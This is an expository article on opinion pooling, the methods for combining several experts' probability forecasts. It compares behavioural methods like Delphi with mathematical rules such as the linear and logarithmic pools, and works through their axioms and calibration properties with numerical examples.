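# Axiomatic and behavioural opinion pooling: combining forecasts by a fixed rule or by letting experts interact

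## Two ways to combine several experts' probabilities

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same events into one set of probabilities. It is needed when someone consults more than one expert and the experts disagree. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) begins with three epidemiologists who have studied the current spread of polio in developed countries. One is 20% sure that polio will be gone by 2030, another 60% and the third 70%. A health ministry planning its vaccine orders needs a single probability to act on, and so does an analyst building a larger model of the disease in which this probability is only one of many inputs.

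In *Delphi*, Norman Dalkey (1967) of the RAND Corporation described how governments and companies usually dealt with such disagreement. He wrote that they either picked a single adviser, for reasons ranging from personal friendship to reputation, or put several knowledgeable people on a committee and waited for them to agree. Dalkey saw dangers in both. Another option is to ask each expert separately and calculate a joint answer from their replies. Since the 1960s, statisticians, philosophers and psychologists have studied whether to calculate an answer or let the experts talk, and what one loses by choosing either.

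### Distributions, evidence and scores

A probability distribution gives each of several possible outcomes a number between 0 and 1. Exactly one of the outcomes will happen, so the numbers add up to 1. Take as a standing example three outcomes, A, B and C, and two experts who report the following:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An event is any set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of those outcomes' probabilities. The event "A or B" has probability 0.9 for expert 1 and 0.5 for expert 2. The experts agree on the probability of B, and therefore of "not B", but disagree on every other uncertain event.

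Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call the list of reported distributions, one for each expert, an opinion profile. Here the profile is the pair (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A pooling function is a rule that turns every admissible profile into one probability distribution. Some rules break down when an expert gives an outcome probability zero, so their definitions have to exclude such profiles as inadmissible. An analyst who reads the two reports, thinks for a while and settles on a number has not used a pooling function, because nobody could work out what the analyst would have done with different reports. However, a rule that always returns expert 1's distribution and ignores everyone else's does meet the definition, and Dietrich and List call it a dictatorship. Choosing among the many possible functions therefore requires further criteria.

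A probability can also be written as odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Expert 1's 0.6 for outcome A corresponds to odds of 3 to 2, and expert 2's 0.2 to odds of 1 to 4. Near 0 or 1, a small change in probability can change the odds by a large factor. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, takes the odds from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1. Odds can also compare one outcome with another. Expert 1's odds on A against C are 6 to 1, and expert 2's are 2 to 5.

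Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a distribution when evidence arrives. The likelihood of an outcome is the probability of the evidence if that outcome is the true one. One multiplies the old probability of each outcome by its likelihood, then divides the products by their total so that they add up to 1. Suppose both experts learn that a test came out positive, which happens with probability 0.2 if A is true, 0.4 if B is true and 0.8 if C is true. Expert 1's products are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.08, which total 0.32, so the revised distribution is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). Expert 2's products are 0.04, 0.12 and 0.40, so the revised distribution is roughly (0.07, 0.21, 0.71).

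Both experts have moved towards C, but expert 1's odds on A against C are still fifteen times expert 2's. Both sets of odds fell by a factor of four, the ratio of the two likelihoods, with expert 1's going from 6 to 1.5 and expert 2's from 0.4 to 0.1. Shared evidence therefore need not remove a disagreement that the experts started with. The calculation assumes that both experts read the test in the same way. Dietrich and List explicitly assume the same, allowing individuals to start from different probabilities but requiring them to agree on how strongly new information supports each possibility.

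One measure of a forecaster's quality is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. But a forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being very useful. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second identifies the days when rain is more likely.

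The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If A occurs, expert 1's forecast of 0.6 for A scores 0.16 and expert 2's forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64. If A does not occur, they score 0.36 and 0.04. Over the 100 days of weather, the forecaster who always said 0.3 averages 0.21 and the colleague averages 0.15. The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes that an event has probability 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.33 from reporting 0.9.

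### Mathematical and behavioural aggregation

The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler wrote the best-known account of the methods for combining experts' probabilities, *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (1999). They wrote it for risk analysts, who often have little hard data on the chances of accidents and other harms and so depend on experts. They divided the methods, as was already customary, into mathematical and behavioural ones. Mathematical aggregation calculates a combined distribution from the distributions the experts report, using anything from a plain average to an elaborate statistical model. Behavioural aggregation puts the experts in contact, face to face or in writing, and tries to bring them to agreement.

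Any method of combining experts' probabilities faces two problems: experts vary in quality, and their errors tend to be correlated. Clemen and Winkler point out that mathematical methods handle both explicitly, while behavioural methods leave them to the conversation. If expert 1 has a much better record than expert 2, an analyst using a mathematical method can give them weights of, for instance, 0.7 and 0.3, which others can inspect and dispute. If both experts formed their views by reading the same government report, their opinions contain less information than two opinions from separate sources would, and a statistical model can include a term for this dependence. With behavioural methods, the hope is that people with better arguments will persuade the others, and that experts who discover they have all read the same report will stop counting it several times. No one writes down a weight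 or a correlation, so it is impossible to say afterwards exactly how much weight each expert had.

A mathematical method shows how it handles dependence between experts, but it may simply ignore that dependence. An average with fixed weights, for example, has no term for shared sources. Equal weights also treat the experts as equally good, an assumption the analyst may not notice making. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than implicit ones, but they can still be false. The analyst also needs a basis for choosing the weights and correlations, and experts who talk to each other may learn things about one another's evidence that an outsider would not have known to ask about.

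Axiomatic pooling is one kind of mathematical aggregation. The analyst first states general requirements, for example that experts who all report the same distribution should get that distribution back, and then works out which pooling functions meet them. Another is the approach that Dietrich and List call supra-Bayesian, in which an imagined observer treats the experts' reports as evidence and applies Bayes' rule to them. The observer needs a probability for every possible set of reports, given each possible outcome. Dietrich and List regard the approach as very natural from a Bayesian standpoint, but they doubt that anyone could supply so rich a model in practice or get a group to agree on it. The Classical Model, which Hanea and Nane (2021) describe in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, is more empirical. The analyst asks the experts questions whose answers are already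 known, or soon will be, and uses their performance to set their weights on the questions that matter.

Many real procedures combine interaction between experts with a fixed rule. In Delphi, the questionnaire method that Dalkey helped to develop, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, and the organisers then report the median. According to Hanea and Nane, some versions of the Classical Model begin with a workshop, before experts give any estimates, in which a facilitator clears up ambiguities in the questions, though a dominating personality may influence everyone's answers. Clemen and Winkler allowed for processes with both mathematical and behavioural parts, and held that no single process is best in all circumstances.

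### What the joint opinion is supposed to be

Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise from a consensus, and the joint distribution of the two experts in the example could be either, however they produced it. In a compromise, each expert keeps a personal opinion and uses the joint one only when speaking or acting for the group. Expert 1 may still believe that A has probability 0.6 while signing a report that gives another figure. In a consensus, the experts adopt the joint distribution as their own, so if expert 1 later has to bet privately on A, expert 1 will use the joint figure.

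Experts can reach a consensus by calculation if they all agree to believe the average of their opinions. Discussion can end in a compromise, as when a committee talks for two days and settles on wording that none of its members believes. The literature also uses "consensus" loosely. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the purpose of Delphi as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts, yet four years later Dalkey wrote that the organisers made no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of opinions in the final round was normal. In Dietrich and List's terms, the median of such a spread is a compromise. Users of the Classical Model speak of "rational consensus", which Hanea and Nane explain as the parties' advance commitment to a method of aggregation. This requires the experts to agree on the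 procedure but not on the probabilities.

Dietrich and List distinguish procedural from epistemic justifications for a joint opinion. A procedural justification is that the joint opinion represents the members' opinions fairly. An epistemic justification is that it reflects what the members know or comes close to the facts. The two can support different weights when some experts are more competent than others. If the two experts are elected members of a board, each may have a claim to equal weight whatever their records. If they are consultants whom a company has hired to forecast, equal weight for the worse forecaster is hard to defend, unless the company cannot tell which one that is.

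The relevant kind of justification often depends on the purpose of combining the opinions. Besides advising a policymaker, Elkin and Pettigrew list judging how accurate a group has been over time, revising one's own opinion after learning that others disagree, and deciding whether a company's board is liable for something it did collectively. They conclude that no pooling strategy works for every occasion. Clemen and Winkler's descriptions of the result changed slightly. In 1999 they said that the combined distribution could ideally be viewed as a summary of the current state of expert opinion. In their 2012 chapter, *Aggregating Probability Distributions*, they wrote of a summary of the current state of information. A summary of opinion could be faithful even if the experts were all wrong in the same way, but a summary of information has to account for how they formed their views.

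The epistemic justification for a pooling formula depends on what information the experts' opinions are based on. Dietrich and List ask whether that information is all shared or partly private, which may depend on whether the group has deliberated first. Experts who have shared their evidence in discussion may still interpret it differently, and a formula applied afterwards only has to reconcile those interpretations. Experts who have never met may each have evidence that the others lack. On Dietrich and List's account, the appropriate formula differs between the two cases, so even someone who plans to combine the opinions by formula needs to know whether the experts have talked.

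### A short history

The idea of adding up people's probabilities is about two centuries old. In the chapter on assemblies in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace considered an assembly that must choose among rival propositions, only one of which can be true. Each voter has an urn with an unlimited supply of balls and distributes them over the propositions according to how probable the voter thinks each one is. The totals then rank the propositions for the assembly. Ballots record only a ranking, however, so Laplace took the average of all the distributions of balls that would fit a given ranking. For three propositions, the shares are in the ratio 11 to 5 to 2. Expert 1's ballot, with A first and C last, would therefore count as about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11), which is very near expert 1's actual distribution. Expert 2's would count as (0.11, 0.28, 0.61), which overstates that expert's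 confidence in C. Laplace also warned that if each member is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority will probably be wrong too, and that this risk grows with the size of the assembly.

The modern name, opinion pooling, dates from "The Opinion Pool", an article the statistician Mervyn Stone published in 1961. Stone considered a group whose members agree on how much they value each possible result of a decision but disagree on the probabilities, and proposed that they act on a weighted average of their probabilities. Dietrich and List trace this rule, the linear pool, to Stone or even to Laplace.

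Olaf Helmer, Dalkey and others developed Delphi at RAND in the same period, the 1950s and 1960s. A photograph from one of their experiments, which the operations research society INFORMS has published as *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, shows the participants in separate cubicles. One of the main axioms about how a group's opinion should respond to new evidence also came from RAND, in a 1964 report by Albert Madansky.

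Soon afterwards, Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) proposed several ways for a decision maker to combine experts' distributions, some using formulas and others using feedback or group discussion, and compared them in experiments. By the 1980s the theoretical literature had grown large enough to need a survey. In *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek (1986) classified the proposed solutions and provided an annotated bibliography, emphasizing how groups form a common belief and how decision makers use experts.

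## Linear pooling and the axioms behind it

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. The analyst gives each expert a weight of zero or more and makes the weights add up to 1. If n experts give an event E the probabilities P₁(E), P₂(E) and so on, and their weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the pooled probability of E is

w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E).

The two experts reported (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for outcomes A, B and C. Equal weights give the pool (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give (0.48, 0.3, 0.22). Both pools add up to 1 without rescaling because each expert's probabilities do. In the polio example, where the epidemiologists' probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, equal weights give 0.5. Elkin and Pettigrew also consider giving the third epidemiologist half the weight of each colleague because this person does not work directly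 on polio, which lowers the pool to 0.46.

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) called linear pooling by far the most popular way to combine probability forecasts, and a review cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) found that most applications still rely on it. The equal-weight version is the most common, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017), which quotes a 1993 remark by Winkler and a colleague that simple averages seem to do at least as well as fancier methods. The theoretical case for linear pooling rests on a few axioms that no other kind of rule satisfies together.

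### The axioms

Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. The function that turns those probabilities into the pooled one can be called the event's local rule, and it may differ between events. In the example, the pool gives A a probability of 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. If expert 1 switched to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the pooled probabilities of B and C would become 0.2 and 0.4, but A's would stay at 0.4.

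Unanimity preservation means that if all experts report the same distribution, the pool is that distribution. If expert 2 also reported (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the average would be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) whatever the weights. Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish a stronger, local version, which requires the pool to keep any probability that all experts give to an event, even if they disagree about other events. Linear pools satisfy this too. In the original example, both experts give B a probability of 0.3, and so does the pool.

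Zero preservation is a narrower condition. It requires that if every expert gives an event probability zero, the pooled probability must also be zero. If both experts had listed a fourth outcome, D, and given it probability zero, the average for D would be zero.

The marginalization property requires that pooling and then ignoring some detail give the same answer as ignoring that detail and then pooling. Suppose the difference between B and C doesn't matter. Merging them first turns the reports for A and "not A" into 0.6 and 0.4 for expert 1 and 0.2 and 0.8 for expert 2, which average to 0.4 and 0.6. Pooling first gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and merging B and C then gives the same result. As Dietrich and List note in their survey, the statistician Kevin McConway proved that this property is equivalent to eventwise independence. Marginalization implies eventwise independence because one can find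 the pooled probability of A by first merging everything else into "not A", which leaves only the experts' probabilities for A to pool.

### Why only weighted averages qualify

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only pooling functions that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Their own versions used zero preservation instead of unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List call the result surprising because eventwise independence seems to allow so many choices of local rules. The requirement that probabilities add up rules out most of them.

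The first step is to show that all events share one local rule. Suppose two experts give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, both give B zero, and C gets the rest. The pool must also give B zero, because the local rule for B has the same inputs as it would if the experts agreed about everything and ruled B out. The pooled probability of "A or B" therefore equals that of A. The experts' probabilities for "A or B" are also 0.6 and 0.2, so the local rules for "A or B" and for A return the same number from these inputs. Swapping A and B shows that the local rule for B returns that number too. The argument works for any other inputs, so A and B have the same local rule.

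If D is this shared rule, then D(0.6, 0.2) is the pooled probability of any event to which expert 1 gives 0.6 and expert 2 gives 0.2. Suppose expert 1 gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of zero, while expert 2 gives A zero and B 0.2. The experts' probabilities for "A or B" are again 0.6 and 0.2, and the pooled probability of "A or B" is the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B. So D(0.6, 0.2) = D(0.6, 0) + D(0, 0.2), and each expert contributes separately.

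By the same reasoning, D(0.6, 0) = D(0.3, 0) + D(0.3, 0), so doubling an expert's probability doubles their contribution. In their proof, Elkin and Pettigrew identify this additive relationship as Cauchy's functional equation. Since pooled probabilities cannot be negative, its only solutions here are fixed multiples, so expert 1 contributes w₁ times their reported probability and expert 2 contributes w₂ times theirs. If both experts consider an event certain, its pooled probability must be 1, so w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

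The proof needs a third outcome to hold whatever probability the experts do not give to A and B. With only two outcomes, other rules qualify, such as the median, which the organisers of Delphi used. If three experts give rain 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the medians for rain and no rain are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1. But if a third expert with the distribution (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) joins the two in the running example, the medians for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6.

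Both axioms are necessary. To be cautious, an analyst could average the experts' distributions and then average the result with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This satisfies eventwise independence, but it changes an opinion that all the experts share. The analyst could instead adopt the distribution of whichever expert gives the highest probability to any single outcome. This preserves unanimity, but it makes the pooled probability of A depend on what the experts think of B and C.

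### Experts with specialities

In practice, therefore, an expert cannot have extra weight on just the events that the expert knows most about. Suppose expert 1 has studied A for years and expert 2 has studied C. Weights that reflect their expertise might be 0.9 and 0.1 for A, equal for B, and 0.1 and 0.9 for C. The pooled probabilities are then 0.56, 0.30 and 0.46, which add up to 1.32 instead of 1.

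The analyst can divide all three by 1.32, which brings A down to about 0.42. But the divisor depends on the experts' probabilities for B and C, so the rule now violates eventwise independence. To keep both axioms, the analyst has to give each expert a single weight for all events, which will be too high for some events and too low for others.

This restriction comes from the assumption that the group needs a probability for every combination of outcomes. Dietrich and List (2017) drop that assumption in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*. In their example, a committee may need to know how likely a blizzard is and how likely interest rates are to rise, but have no use for a probability that at least one of the two will happen. Any two probabilities for those two events are consistent with each other, so the committee can rely mainly on a meteorologist for the blizzard and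 mainly on an economist for the interest rate. Different weights can produce inconsistent probabilities only when the events are logically connected. Even so, Dietrich and List prove that for a large class of incomplete lists of events, independence and suitable versions of unanimity preservation still imply linear pooling.

### The case for eventwise independence

Few people would object to unanimity preservation at first sight, so the argument for linear pools depends mostly on eventwise independence. Part of its appeal is the democratic idea that a group's view on an issue should depend on what its members think about that issue. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, a group considers both a coin toss and whether the global average temperature will reach a new record. The members' opinions about the climate should not affect the group's probability of heads.

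Dietrich and List add two practical arguments. One is that independence lets a group split a large task into smaller ones. A climate panel can combine its opinions on whether greenhouse gases will pass a threshold, then separately on whether Arctic summers will be ice-free. This is true, but the theorem limits how separate the tasks can be. If two subcommittees pool different events and choose their own weights, their answers may be inconsistent, so someone has to fix the weights for all of them in advance. And when the experts have already supplied complete distributions, a computer can apply a more complicated rule just as easily.

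Their other argument is that independence prevents agenda manipulation, in which whoever sets the questions changes an answer by adding or removing other events. Adding "hail" to the list, for instance, should not change the pooled probability of snow. The rescaled rule for specialists allows such manipulation. If the chair asks only about A and "not A", and expert 1 has a weight of 0.9 on that question, the pooled probability of A is 0.56. If the chair asks about A, B and C separately, it falls to 0.42, although neither expert has changed their mind. A chair who wanted A to look unlikely would therefore ask about all three. Linear pooling with fixed weights prevents this, which makes it attractive when the parties do not trust whoever runs the process. However, it protects only the calculation, since a question about hail may still lead an expert to reconsider snow and report a different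 probability.

### What independence ignores

Eventwise independence is much less plausible for events that combine unrelated things. Dietrich and List see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and not on those for snow and for wind. Suppose both experts give "snow or wind" a probability of 0.5. They might both base that figure on snow and rule out wind, or one might have evidence only of snow and the other only of wind. An analyst could reasonably want a higher pooled probability in the second case, where there are two separate grounds for expecting bad weather, but a linear pool gives 0.5 in both.

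Such composite events quickly outnumber the ones people ask about. Dietrich and List calculate that k logically independent events generate 2 to the power 2ᵏ combinations, which is 16 for two events and more than four billion for five. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2013) propose pooling the basic events first and letting the results constrain the derived ones. If the pooled probabilities of snow and wind are 0.3 and 0.4, the probability of "snow or wind" must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. To narrow that range, the group needs a view on how often snow and wind occur together. Under various assumptions this approach still leads to linear pooling of the basic events, so the objection applies more to imposing the independence axiom on every event than to averaging itself.

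*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 1992) gives a stranger example. Mr X wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, so he phones two political science professors he has never met. He suspects that many professors are eccentric, so he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and requests a probability for each of the four combinations. The first professor gives 0.85 to New Jersey and 0.15 to California, with no chance that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The second gives 0.9 to "New Jersey and extraterrestrial" and 0.1 to "California and extraterrestrial".

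After seeing all four numbers, Mr X would give the first professor all the weight. If he had asked only about the residence, he would have received 0.85 and 0.9 for New Jersey, and equal weights would have seemed reasonable. But under the marginalization property, the pooled probability for the residence must be the same whether or not he discards the answers about extraterrestrials before pooling, so he cannot use those answers to decide how much to trust each professor.

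The effect here is small, 0.85 against 0.875, but it would have been much larger if the second professor had given New Jersey 0.1. A defender of linear pooling can reply that Mr X should screen the professors first and then pool their opinions with fixed weights. That is sensible, but the whole procedure, including the screening, then violates independence. Opinions on one subject can be evidence of competence on another, and using that evidence requires giving up the axiom at some stage.

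Linear pools have two other weaknesses unless one expert has all the weight. Updating each expert's probabilities on new evidence and then pooling them can give a different result from pooling first and then updating. Two events can also be correlated in the pool even when every expert considers them independent.

### Why the average is underconfident

A linear pool always lies between the lowest and the highest probability the experts report. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which this looks wrong. A doctor is 97% confident about the right dosage of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but Christensen thinks the colleague's opinion should raise it.

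The reason is easiest to see with forecasters who have different evidence. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Two forecasters each say 0.8 on half of the days and 0.2 on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, and they make their mistakes independently of each other:

| Forecasts | Days | Rainy days | Linear pool | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34 | 32 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
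| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both 0.2 | 34 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

When both forecasters say 0.8, their average is also 0.8, but it rains on 94% of those days because two separate pieces of evidence point to rain. Ranjan and Gneiting proved more generally that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight.

Elkin and Pettigrew give a related proof about trust. Suppose someone would adopt either forecaster's probability on hearing it alone, and the average on hearing both. After hearing 0.8 from the first forecaster, this person must expect their probability to stay at 0.8 on average after hearing the second, so the second forecaster's expected report must also be 0.8. The same must hold for every possible report and with the forecasters' roles reversed, so the two must always agree. In the weather example,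 the second forecaster's average report on days when the first says 0.8 is only about 0.61.

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, had already shown that linear rules can only worsen the calibration of well-calibrated experts who forecast a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, found a short proof that also gives the direction of the error. If a forecaster is calibrated, the percentiles at which outcomes fall in the forecaster's distributions spread evenly between 0 and 1. An outcome's percentile in a linear pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the experts' distributions. Averaging percentiles that are not perfectly correlated reduces their spread, so the pool's percentiles bunch towards the middle. The pooled distribution is therefore too wide, and outcomes land in its tails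 less often than they should.

The amount of underconfidence depends on how much the experts disagree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives an exact formula for this relationship under a family of scoring rules. Underconfidence is measured as the difference between the score a forecaster should expect if their probabilities are right and the score they actually get. For the weather pool, the expected Brier score is 0.189 and the actual score is 0.131. The difference of 0.058 is twice the experts' disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between their forecasts and the pool.

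An underconfident pool can still be better than its members. Each weather forecaster has a Brier score of 0.16, worse than the pool's 0.131. The same paper simulated three equally good forecasters, each of whom knew one of three numbers that helped determine an outcome. On a score for numerical forecasts where lower is better, an equal-weight pool got 0.96 and the individual forecasters 1.05. A forecaster who knew all three numbers would have got 0.68, so averaging captured only part of what the group knew. When one forecaster was about 30% more accurate than the others, the equal-weight pool scored 1.09, worse than that forecaster's 1.01.

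Experts are often overconfident, and linear pooling can help by widening their distributions. Using data from a large risk study, Hora found that an equal-weight pool of overconfident experts could be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts grew from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. Gneiting and Ranjan also think this effect helps explain why linear pooling succeeds in practice. However, nothing guarantees that pooling will widen the distributions by the right amount to offset the experts' overconfidence.

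### Recalibrating and extremizing

Recalibration corrects the pool with a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. In the weather example, the curve would turn 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06, leave 0.5 unchanged, and improve the Brier score from 0.131 to 0.118. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a two-parameter curve taken from the beta distribution. When both parameters equal 1, it leaves the linear pool unchanged. The method needs enough past data to estimate the parameters, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes it as less widely used than the linear pool. Another remedy, from *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014), is to leave out some forecasts before averaging.

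Extremizing is a simpler correction that moves the pooled probability away from 0.5, often by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. In the weather example a power of 2 is exactly right, because squaring the 4 to 1 odds for 0.8 gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. This works because the forecasters had separate evidence. If both had read the same report and so always gave the same forecast, it would rain on 80% of the days when they said 0.8, and extremizing would make a correct forecast overconfident. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) bases its model on the diversity of that information.

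Both corrections violate the axioms that single out the linear pool. Turning two forecasts of 0.8 into 0.94 breaks unanimity preservation, so that axiom is wrong for forecasters with separate evidence. Extremizing also makes an event's pooled probability depend on how the other outcomes are listed. In the running example, the linear pool gives A a probability of 0.4. Squaring the odds of A against "not A" lowers this to 0.31, because A is less likely than B and C together. Squaring the pooled probabilities of A, B and C and rescaling them raises it to 0.47, because A is the most likely of the three.

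## Logarithmic and multiplicative pooling: axioms about new information

With the linear pool, updating on new information before pooling can give a different answer from updating after it. Some rules that multiply probabilities avoid this weakness, and the two main ones are the logarithmic pool and the multiplicative pool. They use almost the same calculation but can give very different results, and the choice between them depends on whether the experts have the same evidence.

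### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average of the experts' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. As in the linear pool, the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. For each outcome x, the analyst calculates

P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

and then divides the results by their total. With two experts and equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities. In the running example, the square roots for A, B and C are about 0.346, 0.300 and 0.224. They total 0.870, so the pool is (0.398, 0.345, 0.257), compared with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for the linear pool.

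Both experts gave B a probability of 0.3, but the logarithmic pool raises it to 0.345. The geometric average of two different numbers is always below their arithmetic average, so the experts' disagreement on A and C makes the three geometric averages sum to less than 1, and rescaling them raises B. If the experts agree on the whole distribution, the pool returns it unchanged, so the rule preserves unanimity. Unlike linear pools, however, it doesn't always preserve agreement on a single event. It also lacks the marginalization property, since merging B and C before pooling changes the probability of A from 0.398 to 0.380.

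For a yes-or-no event, the rule averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, which explains its name. Expert 1's odds on A are 1.5 and expert 2's are 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.61, which corresponds to the probability of 0.380. For the three epidemiologists who gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 to the eradication of polio, Elkin and Pettigrew calculate geometric averages of 0.438 for "eradicated" and 0.458 for "not eradicated". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.489 for "eradicated", close to the linear pool's 0.5.

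The two rules differ more when someone is nearly certain. If one expert says 0.5 and another 0.99, the linear pool is 0.745 and the logarithmic pool 0.91. If the second expert moves to 0.999, the linear pool barely changes, but the logarithmic pool rises to 0.97. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the expert can tell a 1% chance of error from a 0.1% chance.

A probability of zero acts as a veto. If expert 2 gives A zero and has any weight, the product for A is zero whatever expert 1 thinks. A tiny probability has nearly the same effect. When one expert gives an event 0.6 and the other 0.0001, the equal-weight logarithmic pool is about 0.012, against 0.30 for the linear pool. The low value is reasonable if the second expert has something close to proof, but a serious problem if that expert has been careless. If every outcome is vetoed by at least one expert, all the products are zero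 and the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore admit only profiles without zeros.

The formula also works for quantities. According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), engineers use pooling rules of this kind to combine estimates from several sensors. Suppose two experts forecast tomorrow's temperature with bell curves centred on 10 and 20 degrees, both with a standard deviation of 2. Their linear pool has two humps. Their equal-weight logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 15 degrees with the same standard deviation, so it gives the most probability to temperatures that both experts thought unlikely.

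### Updating before or after pooling

The main argument for the logarithmic pool is that it satisfies an axiom called external Bayesianity, which Albert Madansky proposed in 1964. The axiom requires that when everyone learns the same new evidence, updating before or after pooling gives the same result. According to the summary of RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

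Suppose both experts in the running example learn that C is impossible. Expert 1's odds on A against B are 2 to 1, so expert 1 now gives A a probability of 0.667. Expert 2's odds are 2 to 3, so expert 2 gives it 0.4. The group can pool these updated opinions, or take the pool it had before the news and remove C from that. The resulting probabilities for A are:

| | Experts update, then pool | Pool, then update |
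|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.533 | 0.571 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer both ways for any shared evidence. Updating multiplies each expert's probability for an outcome by its likelihood L. For two experts, pooling the updated opinions then gives

(P₁L)^w₁ × (P₂L)^w₂ = P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × L^(w₁+w₂).

Because the weights add up to 1, the last factor is L. The right-hand side is therefore the old pool multiplied by the likelihood, which is what updating the pool produces. Rescaling multiplies every outcome's probability by the same number, so it makes no difference. The proof for more experts is the same.

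Madansky showed that, for linear pools, pooling forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same answer as updating first and then pooling only in special cases. Elkin and Pettigrew state the result for two experts: either one has all the weight, or they agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on how likely the event is given that evidence.

A group whose answer depends on the order of pooling and updating is open to manipulation. With a linear pool, someone who wants A to look likely would hold back the news about C until the experts had reported, because that gives 0.571 instead of 0.533. Dietrich and List point out that such a person may only want to improve the group's opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of a company's board that is liable if its collective probability that a product would injure someone was above some threshold. If the order decides whether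 the board was above it, a finding of liability looks arbitrary.

But Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very probably lost. They then read in the newspaper that she won. Daniel's record is now better than Fang's, so perhaps Daniel should have more weight when the group pools their opinions about today's race.

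The decision theorist Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that pooling linearly and then updating has this effect. The update multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert had given to the news, then rescales the weights. In the running example, expert 1 had given "not C" a probability of 0.9 and expert 2 had given it 0.5, so equal weights become 0.64 and 0.36. With these weights, the experts' updated probabilities of 0.667 and 0.4 average to 0.571. The logarithmic pool keeps its weights fixed, however well each expert predicted the news.

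This is a fair defence of averaging when predictions reveal skill. But the group must keep a record of its earlier opinions, because the updated ones do not show who expected the news. A fixed rule that uses only the latest reports cannot adjust the weights in this way.

### Is the logarithmic pool the only such rule?

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the rules that satisfy the axiom and gave conditions that lead to the geometric average.

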